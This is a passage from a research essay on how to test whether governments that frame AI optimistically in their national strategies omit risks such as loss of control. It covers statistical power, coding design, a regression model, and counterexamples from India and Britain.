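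### Why 74 strategies are too few

A larger sample would help only if enough strategies named the risks. No published count exists for strategies, but 5.6 per cent of US federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. If the same share held for the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, about four would name that risk.

The table shows what four could reveal. In the first row, half the strategies present AI as a net benefit. The other rows replace that framing with a real but crude substitute from Faveri and Bhasin's data, whether a government aims to become a leader in AI, as 59 of the 74 do. The numbers of strategies that name the risk are invented.

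| Strategies with and without the framing | Name the risk, with framing | Name the risk, without framing | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 and 37 | 0 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 59 and 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 59 and 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.18 |

With an even split, the most extreme result possible still misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the uneven split, strategies without the framing could name the risk four times as often as the others (13 per cent against 3 per cent) and the difference would still not be significant. Only the gap of about twelve times in the middle row is significant, and that result depends on a single strategy.

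The true share may be higher, because a national strategy has far more reason to discuss AI's long-term risks than a section on aerial refuelling does. In the last section's table, two of the ten plans named loss of control, though both were borderline. If 20 per cent of the 74 strategies named it, that would be 15. If the two groups were the same size, the test would detect a result such as 11 against four, but not ten against five. None of the ten plans named deception or replication, so there may be nothing to compare for those risks.

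Adding controls makes the shortage of cases worse. A rough rule of thumb is that a statistical model needs about ten positive cases for each factor. Framing, year, length, income and document type make five factors, so the model would need about 50 strategies that name the risk. With 5.6 per cent of strategies naming it, finding 50 would take almost 900 strategies, but only 95 countries have published one.

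### How to design a sound test

A better study would start with all 95 countries, including those that publish only in other languages, and would add earlier and later versions of each strategy. It would code the six risks by the definitions used here and separately record passages that nearly meet them. It would also code environmental harm as a seventh risk, for the reason given above.

The framing is harder to code. One person would first mark every passage that names a risk. They could use the rule from *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in 18 American states. It counted only explicit mentions of a risk, challenge or concern, so "data privacy is important" did not count but a warning that personal data might leak did. A second person would then judge the framing from the remaining text, without seeing where the marked passages had been. A third, who had not seen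 the framing scores, would code the risks from the full text. Two more people would repeat the framing and risk coding on a sample, to measure agreement.

Some governments express caution mainly through what they say about risk, so removing the risk passages will make their strategies look more optimistic than they are. The study would then probably understate any real effect, which is a safer error than a circular result. Sentiment software of the kind Bucher and colleagues used would not avoid the circularity, because it tends to score words such as "threat" and "harm" as negative. A strategy that named many risks would look less optimistic for that reason alone.

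A yes-or-no code for framing would also be nearly useless if almost every strategy got a "yes". The scale needs several grades, such as these:

1. The government leaves open whether AI will be good on balance.
2. It expects AI to be good on balance if certain conditions hold.
3. It treats the benefits as settled.
4. It treats the benefits as settled and argues that moving slowly is the main danger.

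*Regulating AI* scores benefits separately from risks, from zero to two for each topic, which gives another measure of optimism that does not depend on the risks. A strategy that doesn't present AI as a net benefit isn't necessarily neutral. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how narratives about AI risk, including warnings of an apocalypse, constrain what governments do. Strategies built around such warnings should form a separate group, because they would name loss of control almost by definition, and counting them as neutral would exaggerate the effect of optimism.

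The controls each answer a rival explanation:

- **Year:** knowledge of AI's risks and political interest in them have both changed quickly since 2017.
- **Length:** the European strategies ran from 12 to 136 pages, and a longer text has more room for every risk.
- **Income:** poorer countries may have more urgent problems and less influence over AI developers.
- **Document type:** governance texts name loss of control far more often than plans do.

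A single model can then test both parts of the hypothesis. For strategy *i* and risk *r*:

log-odds that *i* names *r* = αᵣ + βFᵢ + γFᵢAᵣ + controls

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, a standard way to model yes-or-no outcomes. F is the framing score, and A is 1 for the four risks of advanced AI and 0 for bias and privacy. α allows some risks to be more common than others. If β is negative, optimistic strategies name bias and privacy less often. If γ is negative, optimism reduces mentions of the four risks more than mentions of bias and privacy. The hypothesis therefore predicts that both γ and β + γ are negative.

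Analyzing all six risks together gives up to 570 yes-or-no answers from 95 strategies. Answers from the same strategy tend to be correlated, so they provide less information than 570 independent cases would, and the model has to account for this. The combined model can still show more than six separate comparisons, some of which would have very few positive cases. A risk that no strategy names would add no information and have to be dropped.

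Comparing successive versions of one country's strategy offers the best chance of separating the effect of framing from that of national circumstances, because a country's language, legal tradition and income change little in four years. Faveri and Bhasin report that by 2025 most major economies had updated their strategies or were doing so. If a government became more optimistic about AI between versions and stopped naming loss of control, while governments whose tone stayed the same kept naming it, that would be fairly good evidence for the hypothesis.

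Loss of control disappeared from Britain's strategies, yet a yes-or-no code for whether they present AI as a net benefit would show no change. The four grades might show a rise in optimism, but the change of government and the new AI Safety Institute could also explain the omission. The comparison is equally unclear for the United States, where the president and the type of document changed at the same time.

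The statistical model can show that optimism about AI and omission of risks go together, but not why drafters left a risk out. Of the evidence discussed here, only earlier drafts and interviews could reveal that. If officials removed a passage on loss of control shortly before publication and left the rest unchanged, researchers could ask them why.

### India and other counterexamples

The Indian committee put innovation ahead of restraint and still listed loss of control among its six risks. So governments that present AI as a net benefit can name such risks, but they may still do so less often than other governments.

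India's guidelines are also an imperfect counterexample, because they are a governance report and the hypothesis is about national strategies. The third Chinese framework is also optimistic and discusses risk openly, but it isn't a national strategy either. Britain's 2021 strategy is a better counterexample, because it is a national strategy that is optimistic but still names the risk.

Changes over time in India and Britain are more informative than any single text. India's 2018 strategy and 2025 guidelines were both optimistic, but only the guidelines named loss of control as a danger. Britain named it in 2021 and omitted it in 2025, under the same broad framing. Whatever role optimism plays, something else must explain when these governments raised the subject, because the framing stayed the same while their coverage changed in opposite directions.

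Optimism may still affect how a government describes a risk it names. The Indian committee, for example, named loss of control only in passing. To capture this, a study should record not only whether a text names the risk but also the length of the passage, its place in the document and any measure attached to it.

### Whether leaving a risk out can be reasonable

A critic could accept that optimism and omission are linked and see nothing wrong with it. Officials who have considered the evidence and think loss of control is unlikely will naturally present AI as good on balance and leave that risk out. Both choices then follow from the same judgement, and the framing does not cause the omission. Hung and colleagues suggest other innocent reasons for thin coverage. Drafters may want to avoid duplicating existing rules, or may write cautiously because they know the limits of their technical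 expertise.

Iluobe and Selvan consider a version of this defence that treats safety as a "luxury good" for governments to pursue once basic needs are met. They reply that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial". I find this convincing for biased lending software, which serves borrowers badly and damages trust in the lender, but less convincing for the four risks, where a serious precaution might delay a useful system by months and the delay would hurt poor countries most.

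The critic's explanation is partly testable, because officials who judge a risk remote can say so, as British ministers did in their 2023 white paper. A study should therefore distinguish between governments that call a risk serious, those that mention it but play it down, and those that don't mention it. If optimistic strategies mostly play the risks down, that would suggest a considered judgement. An omission is harder to interpret because it could result from the framing or from delegation, so coders would need to check whether another official document covers the risk.

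If a government says AI's benefits outweigh its harms, readers can fairly expect it to address the worst harms, because its claim covers all of them. The experts in the Delphi survey took the worst harms seriously. Officials may have good reasons to disagree, but they need to give those reasons to support their claim. A government that only promises to fund computing centres and training has made no claim about AI's overall effects, and can leave loss of control to another department.
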